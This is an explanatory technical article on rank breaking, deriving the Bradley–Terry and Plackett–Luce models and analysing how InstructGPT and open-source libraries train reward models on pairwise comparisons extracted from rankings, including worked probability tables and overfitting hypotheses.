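# Rank breaking: training reward models on pairwise comparisons extracted from rankings

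## Rankings, pairs and the two probability models

Rank breaking is a way of learning from rankings by splitting them into pairwise comparisons. After a person ranks several items, an analyst extracts the comparisons (the first item beat the second, the first beat the third, and so on) and fits a statistical model to them as if each were an independent judgement. Researchers in statistics and computer science developed the technique to combine many people's rankings quickly. It is now a common step in training language models, where the items are different responses to the same prompt and the statistical model is a reward model.

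### Reward models and why labellers rank

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) outlines in three stages. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. The last stage can involve thousands or even millions of batches of fresh responses, too many for people to judge, so the reward model scores them instead. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns the network's final internal state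 into the reward.

The labellers who supply the training data mostly compare responses instead of grading them. Khetan and Oh (2016) point out in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that numerical ratings are often unreliable and that the scale varies from person to person. One labeller's four out of five may be another's three. A ranking has no scale, so two labellers who use numbers differently can still rank responses the same way.

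In the simplest comparison, a labeller reads two responses and picks the better one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, instead asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses, in order to collect comparisons faster. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so a labeller who saw each pair separately would read 72 responses, with each of the nine appearing eight times. A labeller who ranks them reads only nine, but also has to sort them.

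This saving has a theoretical counterpart. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied algorithms that search for the best item in a large collection by repeatedly showing small sets of items and observing noisy preferences among them. If each answer ranks the top m items of the set instead of naming only the winner, the number of rounds needed can fall by a factor of up to m. They also proved a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, described below, and it concerns finding one best item, a narrower task than learning a reward for every response.

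Labellers also disagree with one another. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about which response is better, and a method for learning rewards needs to model the probability of each verdict given the rewards. The Bradley–Terry model does this for pairs and the Plackett–Luce model for whole rankings.

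### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose that each response i has a positive strength w_i. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that i beats j in a direct comparison at i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so it is usual to write w_i = exp(r_i) and let the network produce r_i. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) then gives

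P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response changes no probability, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point after training by shifting the reward model's output so that responses written by their labellers had an average reward of 0.

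To train a reward model on a pair, the developer takes the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's actual verdict and minimises its negative logarithm:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When the two rewards are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls to about 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is 3 higher than the other's, and rises to about 3.05 when it is 3 lower, so the pairs that the network orders wrongly have the most influence on training. Minimising the total loss over a set of independent comparisons is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

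### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a ranking of any length. It builds the ranking from the top down. The first place goes to one of the K responses, chosen with probability proportional to its strength w = exp(r). The second place goes to one of the K − 1 responses that remain, again with probability proportional to strength, and so on until a single response is left for last place. If the responses carry the numbers 1 to K in the order in which the labeller ranked them, and ≻ means "ranks above", the probability of the ranking is

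P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = w_1/(w_1 + … + w_K) × w_2/(w_2 + … + w_K) × … × w_{K−1}/(w_{K−1} + w_K)

When K = 2, only one factor remains, the Bradley–Terry probability. The negative logarithm of the whole product is the listwise loss, also called the K-wise loss, which can be used to train a reward model on rankings without splitting them into pairs. Lambert gives the early Starling models as an example.

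At every stage, the odds between two responses depend only on their own strengths. If w_i is twice w_j, then i is twice as likely as j to take the next place, whichever other responses are still unranked. Economists and statisticians call this Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is an assumption about how people choose, and a labeller may well violate it when two responses are nearly identical.

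A labeller need not literally pick a winner, then a runner-up, for the formula to hold. The same distribution follows from a different story, in which the labeller forms one noisy impression of each response and then sorts the impressions. Let the impression of response i be

u_i = r_i + Z_i

where r_i is the true reward and the Z_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−z)). Khetan and Oh state that sorting these impressions from highest to lowest produces Plackett–Luce rankings, and that an equivalent description uses exponentially distributed variables. The second description leads to a short proof.

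Define X_i = exp(−u_i) and think of it as the time at which response i finishes a race. A higher impression means an earlier finish, so the order of finishing is the labeller's ranking from best to worst. For any time t > 0, the probability that i is still running is

P(X_i > t) = P(Z_i < −log t − r_i) = exp(−exp(log t + r_i)) = exp(−w_i t)

This is the exponential distribution with rate w_i. The model uses the Gumbel distribution because adding to an item's reward then multiplies its rate.

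Next, we find the probability that i finishes first. The probability density of i finishing at time t is w_i exp(−w_i t), and the probability that all the others are still running then is the product of exp(−w_j t) over all j ≠ i. Multiplying these gives w_i exp(−Wt), where W is the sum of all K strengths. Integrating over t from zero to infinity gives w_i / W, the first factor of the Plackett–Luce formula.

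The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that if a response is still running at time t, its remaining time has the same distribution as its full time had at the start. Once the winner finishes, the other K − 1 responses therefore begin a new race with the same rates, and response j wins it with probability w_j / (W − w_i). Repeating the argument for each later place gives the remaining factors.

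The race also connects the two models, because whether i finishes before j depends only on X_i and X_j, however many others are running. In a Plackett–Luce ranking of any length, i therefore ranks above j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j), the same probability the Bradley–Terry model gives for a direct comparison. This result applies to each pair taken by itself and does not establish whether several pairs from the same ranking can be treated as separate comparisons.

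A small example makes these formulas concrete. Take three responses a, b and c with exp(r) equal to 2, 1 and 1, so that a has a reward of log 2, about 0.69, and the other two have a reward of 0. Three responses have six possible orders:

| Ranking | Chance of the first place | Chance of the second place | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 2/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | 2/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
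| b ≻ a ≻ c | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

The best response comes first with probability 1/2 and last with probability 1/6. It ranks above b in the first, second and fourth rows, whose probabilities sum to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same value, 2/(2 + 1). Responses b and c are equally good, so each ranks above the other half the time.

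### Breaking a ranking into pairs

Suppose now that a labeller has ranked four responses E ≻ F ≻ G ≻ H. The ranking implies six comparisons:

- E beats F
- E beats G
- E beats H
- F beats G
- F beats H
- G beats H

Rank breaking extracts some or all of the pairwise comparisons implied by a ranking and fits a model for pairs to them. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the developer sums −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over the extracted pairs, treating them as independent judgements. Full breaking uses all the pairs of a complete ranking and gives them equal weight.

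A complete ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of K. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking.

Some labellers rank only their favourites and leave the rest in an unordered heap at the bottom. This is one kind of partial ranking, a ranking that leaves the order among some responses unknown. If the labeller orders the top m of K responses, the first beats K − 1 others, the second beats K − 2, and the m-th beats K − m. Saha and Gopalan, whose search algorithm uses rank breaking to keep its tally of wins, give the sum as

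m(2K − m − 1)/2

For K = 9, naming only the best response yields 8 pairs, and ranking the top three yields 21. Ranking the top eight yields all 36, since the remaining response must be ninth.

### Ways of choosing the pairs

An analyst need not use every pair. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, by Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), introduced the idea of describing the chosen pairs with a graph, called a breaking, whose points are the positions in a ranking, from first to last. A line between positions 2 and 5 means that the analyst compares the responses in those positions, and two positions without a line between them contribute no comparison. The analyst applies the same graph to every ranking, so the responses compared can differ from one ranking to the next. In the three-response example, a line between positions 1 and 2 yields a comparison of a with b when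 the ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c, and of b with c when it is b ≻ c ≻ a.

The table lists the main breakings and what each extracts from E ≻ F ≻ G ≻ H. K is the number of responses, and k is a number of positions, except in the fourth row, where it is one particular position. Azari Soufiani and colleagues define the first five breakings. The last two are simple ways to keep fewer pairs, and the same kind of graph can describe them.

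| Breaking | Positions that it compares | Number of pairs | Pairs from E ≻ F ≻ G ≻ H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every position with every other | K(K−1)/2 | EF, EG, EH, FG, FH, GH |
| Top-k | Each of the first k positions with all positions below it | k(2K−k−1)/2 | for k = 2: EF, EG, EH, FG, FH |
| Bottom-k | The last k positions with one another | k(k−1)/2 | for k = 3: FG, FH, GH |
| Position-k | Position k with all positions below it | K−k | for k = 2: FG, FH |
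| Adjacent | Each position with the next | K−1 | EF, FG, GH |
| Best against worst | The first position with the last | 1 | EH |
| Disjoint pairs | First with second, third with fourth, and so on | K/2, rounded down | EF, GH |

Several of these breakings correspond to what a labeller might reveal. A top-k breaking contains every pair implied by an ordering of only the best k responses, and a bottom-k breaking does the same for the worst k. A position-k breaking suits a labeller who names the response in one position and the set of responses below it. Adjacent breaking keeps the fewest comparisons that still determine the whole ranking.

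Position-k breakings can also be combined to form other breakings. Position-1 is the same as top-1. Combining position-1 and position-2 gives top-2, and combining all positions through the second-to-last gives full breaking. The comparisons that a top-k breaking leaves out form the bottom-(K−k) breaking. For example, given E ≻ F ≻ G ≻ H, top-2 omits only the comparison of G with H, which is the bottom-2 breaking.

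An analyst can also form disjoint pairs at random instead of pairing neighbouring positions. The analyst pairs the responses before looking at the ranking, then uses the ranking only to see which response in each pair ranked higher. Each response still appears in at most one comparison, but the selection no longer follows a fixed graph over positions, because a random pair may take the first and second places in one ranking and the first and last in another.

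### Where the practice comes from

The name and method of rank breaking come from rank aggregation, the problem of combining many people's preferences over the same items into one order or set of scores. Elections are the oldest case, but the problem also arises with restaurant ratings, combined results from several search engines and crowdsourced judgements. The field already had fast algorithms for pairwise comparisons, which an analyst could use directly after turning rankings into pairs. One of them, Rank Centrality, by Negahban and colleagues, uses the tallies of wins to define a random walk among the items that tends to move towards winners. It scores each item by the share of time the walk spends on it.

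Azari Soufiani and colleagues wanted to save time even on complete rankings. The classical method for fitting the Plackett–Luce model was the iterative minorise–maximise algorithm, in which the time per iteration grows with the cube of the number of items, multiplied by the number of rankings. For each ranking, the time needed to extract all pairs grows only with the square of the number of items, and the time needed to extract adjacent pairs is proportional to the number of items. Solving a single system of linear equations then gives the strengths, in a time that does not depend on the number of rankings. In their timings on simulated rankings, the whole calculation with full breaking took less time than one iteration of the classical algorithm.

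Their equations use a balance between pairwise probabilities instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. For any two items under the model, the probability that i beats j, multiplied by j's strength, equals the probability that j beats i, multiplied by i's strength. For a and b in the example, 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. The method adds up these terms over an item's opponents and looks for strengths that balance every item's wins against its losses. Khetan and Oh instead fit the Bradley–Terry model to the extracted pairs by maximum likelihood, which is the form of rank breaking used in reward modelling.

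Breaking rankings into pairs can save far more computation when the rankings are partial. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of a partial ranking is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it. Khetan and Oh give the example of a person who reveals only which item is in position p, which items are above it and which are below. The items above could be in any of (p−1)! orders, and the likelihood has a term for each order. With 20 items and p = 11, that is 10!, or 3,628,800, terms for each person. Breaking the same answer into pairs gives 109 comparisons: 10 of higher items with the named one, 9 of the named one with lower items, and 90 of higher items with lower ones. Using pairs can reduce accuracy, however, and Khetan and Oh warn that a careless choice of pairs from partial rankings can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

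Neither of these savings matters much for a reward model trained on complete rankings of four to nine responses. The Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking of nine is a product of eight fractions, all computed from nine rewards that the network has to produce either way, and this arithmetic is negligible next to the computation needed to run the network. Pairs seem to have entered reward modelling because Ouyang and colleagues were building on work by Stiennon and colleagues on summarisation, in which the reward model was trained on comparisons between two outputs. Ouyang and colleagues could split rankings into pairs and use the same pairwise loss.

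## How InstructGPT trains on all pairs from one prompt together

The simplest way to train a reward model on rankings is to extract every pair, shuffle the pairs from all prompts together, and train on them like any other comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data: it fitted accidents of the training comparisons and predicted new ones less well. They solved the problem by training on all the pairs from one prompt in the same update, which also took much less computation.

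### The training set-up

InstructGPT's labellers first rated each response on its own, from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and then ranked all the responses to the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged them to declare a tie when two responses seemed similarly good, and dropped tied pairs before training because a tie has no winner.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters and was used to train InstructGPT models of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable, and using it in reinforcement learning would have required far more computation.

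Training made one pass, or epoch, over the rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It updated the network's parameters once after each batch of 64 prompts, so the whole run took roughly 500 updates. A batch could contain up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs, if every prompt had nine responses and no ties.

Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference to the results. Adding epochs made the reward model overfit quickly, and its validation loss clearly worsened. The supervised models that the same team trained on labellers' demonstrations also overfitted after one epoch, as measured by validation loss, but further training still improved their responses according to human raters, so the team continued for 16 epochs. They report no such benefit for the reward model, and Lambert describes a single epoch as the most common practice in reward modelling.

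Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping the pairs by prompt gave much better validation accuracy and log loss than shuffling them. Log loss is the average of the Bradley–Terry loss over the comparisons, and overfitting can make it much worse while hardly changing accuracy. For example, a model that predicts the labeller's choice correctly 73% of the time has a log loss of 0.58 if it assigns each prediction a probability of 0.73. If it has become overconfident and assigns each a probability of 0.95, its log loss is 0.85, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each response in a pair a probability of 0.5.

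The size of the improvement is unknown because neither the description of the method nor the appendix on reward model training gives figures for the shuffled version. The published accuracies come from an experiment on whether reward models generalise to new labellers. The team split the labellers into five groups, trained models on four groups at a time, and measured 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy on labellers from the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% on those from the remaining group. All of these models used the final training settings, so their accuracies can't be used to measure the effect of grouping.

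### One update, step by step

For each prompt in a batch, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network once on each of the K responses, together with the prompt, to obtain K rewards.
2. For every pair without a tie, subtract the reward of the lower-ranked response from the reward of the higher-ranked one.
3. Compute −log σ of each difference and average the results.
4. Backpropagate, which means working backwards through the network to find how each parameter affects the loss.

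The developer combines the results for all 64 prompts and then changes the parameters once. For the three-response example with the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, the loss from step 3 is

L = −(1/3) × [log σ(r_a − r_b) + log σ(r_a − r_c) + log σ(r_b − r_c)]

Each reward appears in two of the three terms, but the network computes it only once.

### The gradient for one response

The derivative of the loss with respect to a single reward has a simple form. The derivative of −log σ(z) is σ(z) − 1. If response i beat response j, their pair contributes −log σ(r_i − r_j), and its derivative with respect to r_i is

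σ(r_i − r_j) − 1

If i lost, the pair contributes −log σ(r_j − r_i), and the derivative with respect to r_i is

1 − σ(r_j − r_i) = σ(r_i − r_j)

In both cases, the result is the probability that i would beat j under the current rewards, minus 1 if i did beat j and minus 0 if it did not. Adding up over all of i's opponents and dividing by the number of pairs gives, for a complete ranking without ties,

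∂L/∂r_i = (expected wins of i − actual wins of i) / (K(K−1)/2)

Under the current rewards, response i's expected number of wins is the sum of σ(r_i − r_j) over its K − 1 opponents. Gradient descent pushes the response's reward up if it won more comparisons than expected and down if it won fewer, in proportion to the difference.

The table shows these quantities for the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, first for an untrained model that gives every response a reward of 0, and then for a model that has the true rewards of log 2, 0 and 0. Each push is a response's actual wins minus its expected wins, before dividing by the number of pairs, which is three.

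| Response | Actual wins | Expected wins, untrained | Push, untrained | Expected wins, true rewards | Push, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | +1 | 4/3 | +2/3 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | +1/6 |
| c | 0 | 1 | −1 | 5/6 | −5/6 |

The pushes always sum to zero, because every comparison raises one reward by as much as it lowers the other. In the untrained model, b gets no push because its win over c and its loss to a cancel. The last column shows that a single ranking changes the rewards even in a correct model. In the probability-weighted average over the six possible rankings, a wins exactly 4/3 comparisons and b and c win 5/6 each, so these changes cancel over many rankings.

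The formula also shows why grouping saves computation in the backward pass. However many comparisons include a response, their gradients with respect to its reward add up to one number. The developer can compute that number from the K rewards alone, then backpropagate through the network once per response.

### How much computation grouping saves

Running the network accounts for nearly all the computation, so the number of responses it processes is a good measure of the total. If a developer scores both responses afresh for every pair, each of the K responses goes through the network K − 1 times, whereas with grouping each goes through once.

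| Responses ranked | Pairs | Evaluations, pairs scored separately | Evaluations, grouped | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 3 times |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 6 | 5 times |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 9 | 8 times |

Ouyang and colleagues give a smaller figure because they compare one forward pass per response with K(K−1)/2 passes for separate pairs, or 9 passes with 36 for nine responses. They evidently count each pair as one pass, as if the network processed the two responses side by side, but it still has to process 72 responses. InstructGPT's prompts and responses could each be about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. At that limit, training on a ranking of nine responses involves processing about 144,000 tokens when the pairs are separate and 18,000 when they are together.

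This saving depends on the reward model scoring each response separately. Lambert describes a generative reward model as a language model that reads two responses and writes which one is better. Such a model needs a separate run for each comparison. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a guide to reinforcement learning, describes a circular scheme that reduces the number of comparisons. With 16 responses to a prompt, there are 120 possible pairs, but the scheme makes only 16 comparisons, one per response.

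A reward model can also score all the responses to a prompt in a single forward pass, instead of using one pass per response. Yang, Ma and colleagues do this in *You Only Judge Once* by joining the responses into one input, which they report can be up to N times faster for N responses. They train on the scores of all the candidates together instead of on separate pairs. The scores are no longer independent, since the network can take the other candidates into account when it scores each one.

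### The objective, the order of updates and the weight of each prompt

InstructGPT's procedure combines choices that a developer could make separately. One is the objective, the total loss that training is meant to minimise, which includes the choice of how much weight to give each prompt. Another is the order of updates, which determines which comparisons change the network at the same time.

Grouping pairs by prompt does not by itself change the objective. If every pair in the dataset has equal weight, the total loss is the same sum whether the pairs are grouped or shuffled, so the same rewards minimise it. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before each update would give identical results either way.

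In practice, the network changes after every batch, so the order of the comparisons matters. Shuffling a large dataset almost always puts the eight comparisons that involve one of nine responses into different batches. The response then takes part in eight separate updates (K − 1 for K responses), instead of the single update it takes part in when all pairs from a prompt are grouped together.

A small calculation suggests that separate updates alone do not push rewards too far. Suppose the rewards of a, b and c are three free numbers that start at 0, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 trains them on the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, without dividing by the number of pairs. One grouped update gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Three separate updates, first on a and b, then on a and c, then on b and c, give 0.88, 0.03 and −0.91. The separate updates move the rewards slightly less because the later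 ones start from rewards that the earlier ones have already improved. If shuffling causes overfitting, the cause probably lies in how a network computes rewards from text, which this calculation leaves out.

Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs can change the objective. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses contributes 36 terms and a prompt with four contributes 6, so the longer ranking has six times the weight. With the division, the two prompts count equally. If every prompt had the same number of responses, the division would only multiply the whole loss by a constant, and the same model would minimize it. Equal weight per prompt is not obviously the best choice, since a ranking of nine responses carries more information than a ranking of four.

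Order and weight can be combined in four ways:

| | Every pair counts equally | Every prompt counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs shuffled** | Pool all the pairs and shuffle them | Shuffle the pairs, but divide each pair's loss by the number of pairs from its prompt |
| **Pairs grouped** | Add up the losses of all pairs in the batch | Average the losses within each prompt, then average over prompts |

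Ouyang and colleagues appear to have compared the top-left arrangement with the bottom-right one. These differ in both order and weight, so the comparison cannot show which of the two caused the improvement.

### Ambiguities in the printed loss

It takes some interpretation even to place InstructGPT in the bottom-right cell. Ouyang and colleagues print the loss as

loss(θ) = −(1 / (K(K−1)/2)) × E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

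where θ stands for the parameters of the network, x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other. E denotes an average over triples (x, y_w, y_l) drawn from the dataset of human comparisons.

An average over comparisons already includes a division by their number, so the purpose of the factor in front is unclear. The factor also contains K, which varied from prompt to prompt and therefore cannot stand outside the average as a single number. The formula has at least three readings, and they give very different weights to long rankings:

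| Reading | Weight of a nine-response prompt relative to a four-response prompt |
|---|---|
| K is a constant, and the average runs over all pairs | 6 |
| K depends on the prompt, and the average runs over all pairs | 1 |
| K depends on the prompt, and the average picks a prompt first, then one of its pairs | 1/6 |

The middle reading fits the surrounding description best, since Ouyang and colleagues treat all the comparisons from a prompt as a single batch element. Lambert also understands the method this way and writes that developers average a prompt's comparisons together so that each prompt contributes one grouped update, although he prints the formula with the factor in the same place. A version without the ambiguity would be

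L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ_n (1/m_n) × Σ_(i,j) −log σ(r_i − r_j)

where N is the number of prompts, the inner sum runs over the pairs from prompt n in which i beat j, and m_n is the number of those pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues do not specify whether the divisor m_n includes tied pairs, which are dropped from training. Suppose a labeller ranks E first, ties F with G, and puts H last. Five of the six pairs remain after the tie is dropped. Dividing by six gives the prompt 5/6 of the weight of a prompt without ties, while dividing by five gives it full weight. For nine responses in three tied groups of three, 27 of 36 pairs remain, and the weight is either 3/4 or 1. Because Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties, the choice of divisor may have affected many prompts. Dropping ties also discards the labeller's judgement that two responses were about equally good.

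### Why shuffling might cause overfitting

In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to repeated data. When the comparisons are shuffled, each response can appear in K − 1 separate gradient updates. The reward model overfits when it trains on the same data for more than one epoch, so they reason that repeating data within an epoch also makes it overfit.

Lambert puts more emphasis on correlation and weight. He says comparisons from one prompt are highly correlated because they share that prompt, and shuffling them naively leads to overfitting. He adds that without reweighting, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss because they produce more pairs. Averaging all the comparisons from a prompt in one update addresses both problems. The two accounts overlap, since Ouyang and colleagues also mention correlation in their main text, and Lambert also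 notes that grouping stops a prompt from appearing in many separate batches.

Because pairs from one ranking are correlated, 36 of them contain less information than 36 independent judgements. This is equally true when the pairs are together in one batch, so correlation alone cannot explain why the two arrangements gave different results.

Unequal weight also looks too weak to be the main cause. If every K from four to nine were equally common, weighting prompts by their number of pairs would give an effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares) of about 78% of the number of prompts. Losing the equivalent of a fifth of the prompts would make a reward model somewhat less accurate but seems unlikely to make it overfit in a single epoch. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how common each K was, so the true figure could differ.

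Repetition is a more plausible cause of the overfitting, and correlation between comparisons probably makes it worse. An update on "a beats b" raises the reward the network gives to a. Part of the increase may come from qualities that make other responses good too, and part from quirks of a's wording. When a later appears against c, the quirks help to predict the outcome, because a response that won one comparison in a ranking tends to win others. The training loss falls, but the quirks are useless for judging new responses. In a grouped update, the network scores a only once, before any of a's comparisons have changed the parameters, so memorised quirks cannot help with the rest of the ranking.

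The number of updates could also have contributed. If the shuffled run used batches of 64 pairs, it made between 6 and 36 times as many updates in one epoch as a run with batches of 64 prompts, depending on the mix of K. Ouyang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so smaller batches or a smaller loss would not have shortened the steps in proportion. They found that changing the learning rate by 50% had little effect, but a sixfold increase in updates is far outside that range. They do not report the batch size of the shuffled run, so simple overtraining remains possible.

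An experiment could separate these explanations by training a model with each of the four combinations of order and weight, using the same number of updates and tuning the learning rate separately for each. Both grouped versions should avoid overfitting if repetition is the cause, while both versions that count prompts equally should avoid it if weight is the cause. A simpler test would give every prompt the same number of responses, so that all prompts count equally either way and any remaining difference would have to come from the order of updates.

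To separate the effects of repetition and correlation, an experimenter needs to control the labels, which a simulated labeller makes possible. They could assign each response a known reward and create two sets of verdicts on the same responses. One set would come from a single Plackett–Luce ranking per prompt, and the other from an independent Bradley–Terry draw for each pair. Each comparison would have the same probabilities in both sets, and each response would appear equally often, so only the dependence between verdicts would differ. If shuffled training overfitted equally on both sets, repeated text would be enough to explain the overfitting. If it overfitted much more on the comparisons from rankings, correlation would matter as well.

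### How current training code handles pairs

Much of the open-source code for training reward models treats each pair as a separate example instead of grouping pairs by prompt. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for the widely used TRL training library, is typical. It specifies one chosen and one rejected response per dataset row and defines the loss as the plain average of −log σ over these rows. Its data preparation example filters out ties. By default, the library samples rows at random and trains for three epochs.

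These defaults are poorly suited to rankings split into pairs. If a developer split rankings of nine responses into all their pairs and kept the defaults, each response would go through the network 24 times, eight times in each of three epochs. In the InstructGPT project, a similar arrangement led to overfitting after one epoch. The documentation does not describe any way to group rows by prompt.

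Other libraries store data in a similar way. XTuner puts a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response on each line, and PyTorch's reinforcement learning library keeps the chosen and rejected responses in two parallel collections. Ai2's instructions for reproducing its Tülu 3 reward model also record the rewards of chosen and rejected responses and a log-sigmoid loss. The format in NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* looks better suited to rankings, since each prompt comes with a list of ranked responses, but reward model training currently accepts only two responses per list.

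With one pair per prompt, random sampling is harmless because no response appears twice in an epoch. Some developers discard comparisons so that each prompt has only one pair. In an open training recipe, RLHFlow (2024) took one comparison per prompt from SHP, a dataset of scored responses, and required the better response to have more than twice the score of the other. This left 55,916 pairs, but it lost whatever the discarded comparisons could have added.

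Turning off shuffling partly solves the problem. A copy of the LLaMA-Factory reward trainer on Hugging Face has an option to read the dataset in its original order. If all the pairs from a prompt are next to each other in the file and the batch is large enough to hold them, most will be used in the same update. The trainer still processes a response again for every pair that contains it, so turning off shuffling doesn't reduce computation.

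Code that groups whole rankings does exist. In a test file from the older Open-Assistant project, reproduced by Qodo, the function that assembles batches takes a prompt with all its ranked replies, three in the example, and returns them together with what appear to be markers of where each prompt's replies begin and end. Once the data arrive in this form, the loss itself is short. In PyTorch, for one prompt whose K responses are in order from best to worst, it is:

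```python
scores = reward_model(responses)               # K rewards, best response first
i, j = torch.triu_indices(K, K, offset=1)      # every pair with i ranked above j
loss = -F.logsigmoid(scores[i] - scores[j]).mean()
```

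## How pairs from one ranking depend on one another

The pairs from one ranking are connected in two ways, but the loss in the code above adds them up as if the labeller had made each comparison separately. First, each response appears in K − 1 pairs, and the labeller's noisy impression of that response affects them all. Second, the pairs come from one labeller reading one prompt, so a personal taste or a misreading can bias many of them in the same direction. The Plackett–Luce model includes the shared impressions, so their effect can be calculated exactly, but it leaves out shared tastes and misreadings.

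Statisticians also know of dependence between comparisons from other kinds of comparison data. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, treats the Bradley–Terry model as one for independent data and separately covers models that allow for dependence.

### A ranking cannot contradict itself

The clearest sign that pairs from one ranking depend on one another is that some combinations of outcomes never occur. Three responses form three pairs with two possible outcomes each, which gives eight combinations, but there are only six possible rankings. The other two combinations are cycles: a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or the reverse. A labeller can produce a cycle by judging the three pairs separately, but not by ranking the responses.

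In the running example, where a, b and c have strengths 2, 1 and 1, independent Bradley–Terry judgements of the three pairs would produce a cycle with probability 2/9. The chance that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the reverse cycle has the same chance.

| Pattern | Probability with separate judgements | Probability with a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 2/9 | 1/4 |
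| a ≻ c ≻ b | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | 1/18 | 1/12 |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | 1/18 | 1/12 |
| Either cycle | 2/9 | 0 |

Each pair taken by itself has the same probabilities in both columns. The columns differ only in how the verdicts go together.

The constraint tightens quickly as K grows. Nine responses form 36 pairs, which allow 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) patterns of verdicts, but only 362,880 of those patterns correspond to a ranking. If the nine responses were equally good and a labeller judged every pair separately, the verdicts would form a ranking about once in 189,000 attempts.

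Mathematicians call a complete set of pairwise results a tournament. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that a tournament is consistent with a ranking exactly when it contains no cycle of three, and that Kendall and Smith proposed counting these cycles, called circular triads, to measure how far a set of comparisons departs from a single ranking. Checking threes is enough because a longer cycle always implies a shorter one. If i beats j, j beats k and the cycle continues from k back to i, then either k beats i, which closes a cycle of three, or i beats k, so the cycle can skip j.

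If a labeller judged every pair of nine equally good responses separately, an average of 21 of the 84 groups of three would be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A ranking cannot contain such cycles, so a developer who finds none in data extracted from rankings learns nothing about how consistent the labellers are.

*Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2011), which studies survey respondents who ranked several items, satisfies the constraint by modeling whole patterns and allowing only the transitive ones. This avoids treating the pairs as independent, but it can change what the rewards mean. If we delete the cycles from the middle column of the table and rescale the rest to sum to 1, a beats b with probability 5/7, not 2/3. Ruling out cycles is not enough to recover the Plackett–Luce model, which also determines how likely each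 remaining pattern is.

### Correlations between pairs

Suppose that a, b and c have equal rewards, so all six orders are equally likely. The probability that a beats b is 1/2, and so is the probability that a beats c. If these two outcomes were independent, both would occur with probability 1/4. In a ranking, both occur exactly when a comes first, which has probability 1/3. Their covariance is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and each has variance 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3.

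If all six orders of a, b and c are equally likely, "a beats b" and "b beats c" each have probability 1/2. Both hold only in the order a ≻ b ≻ c, which has probability 1/6, so their covariance is 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12 and their correlation is −1/3.

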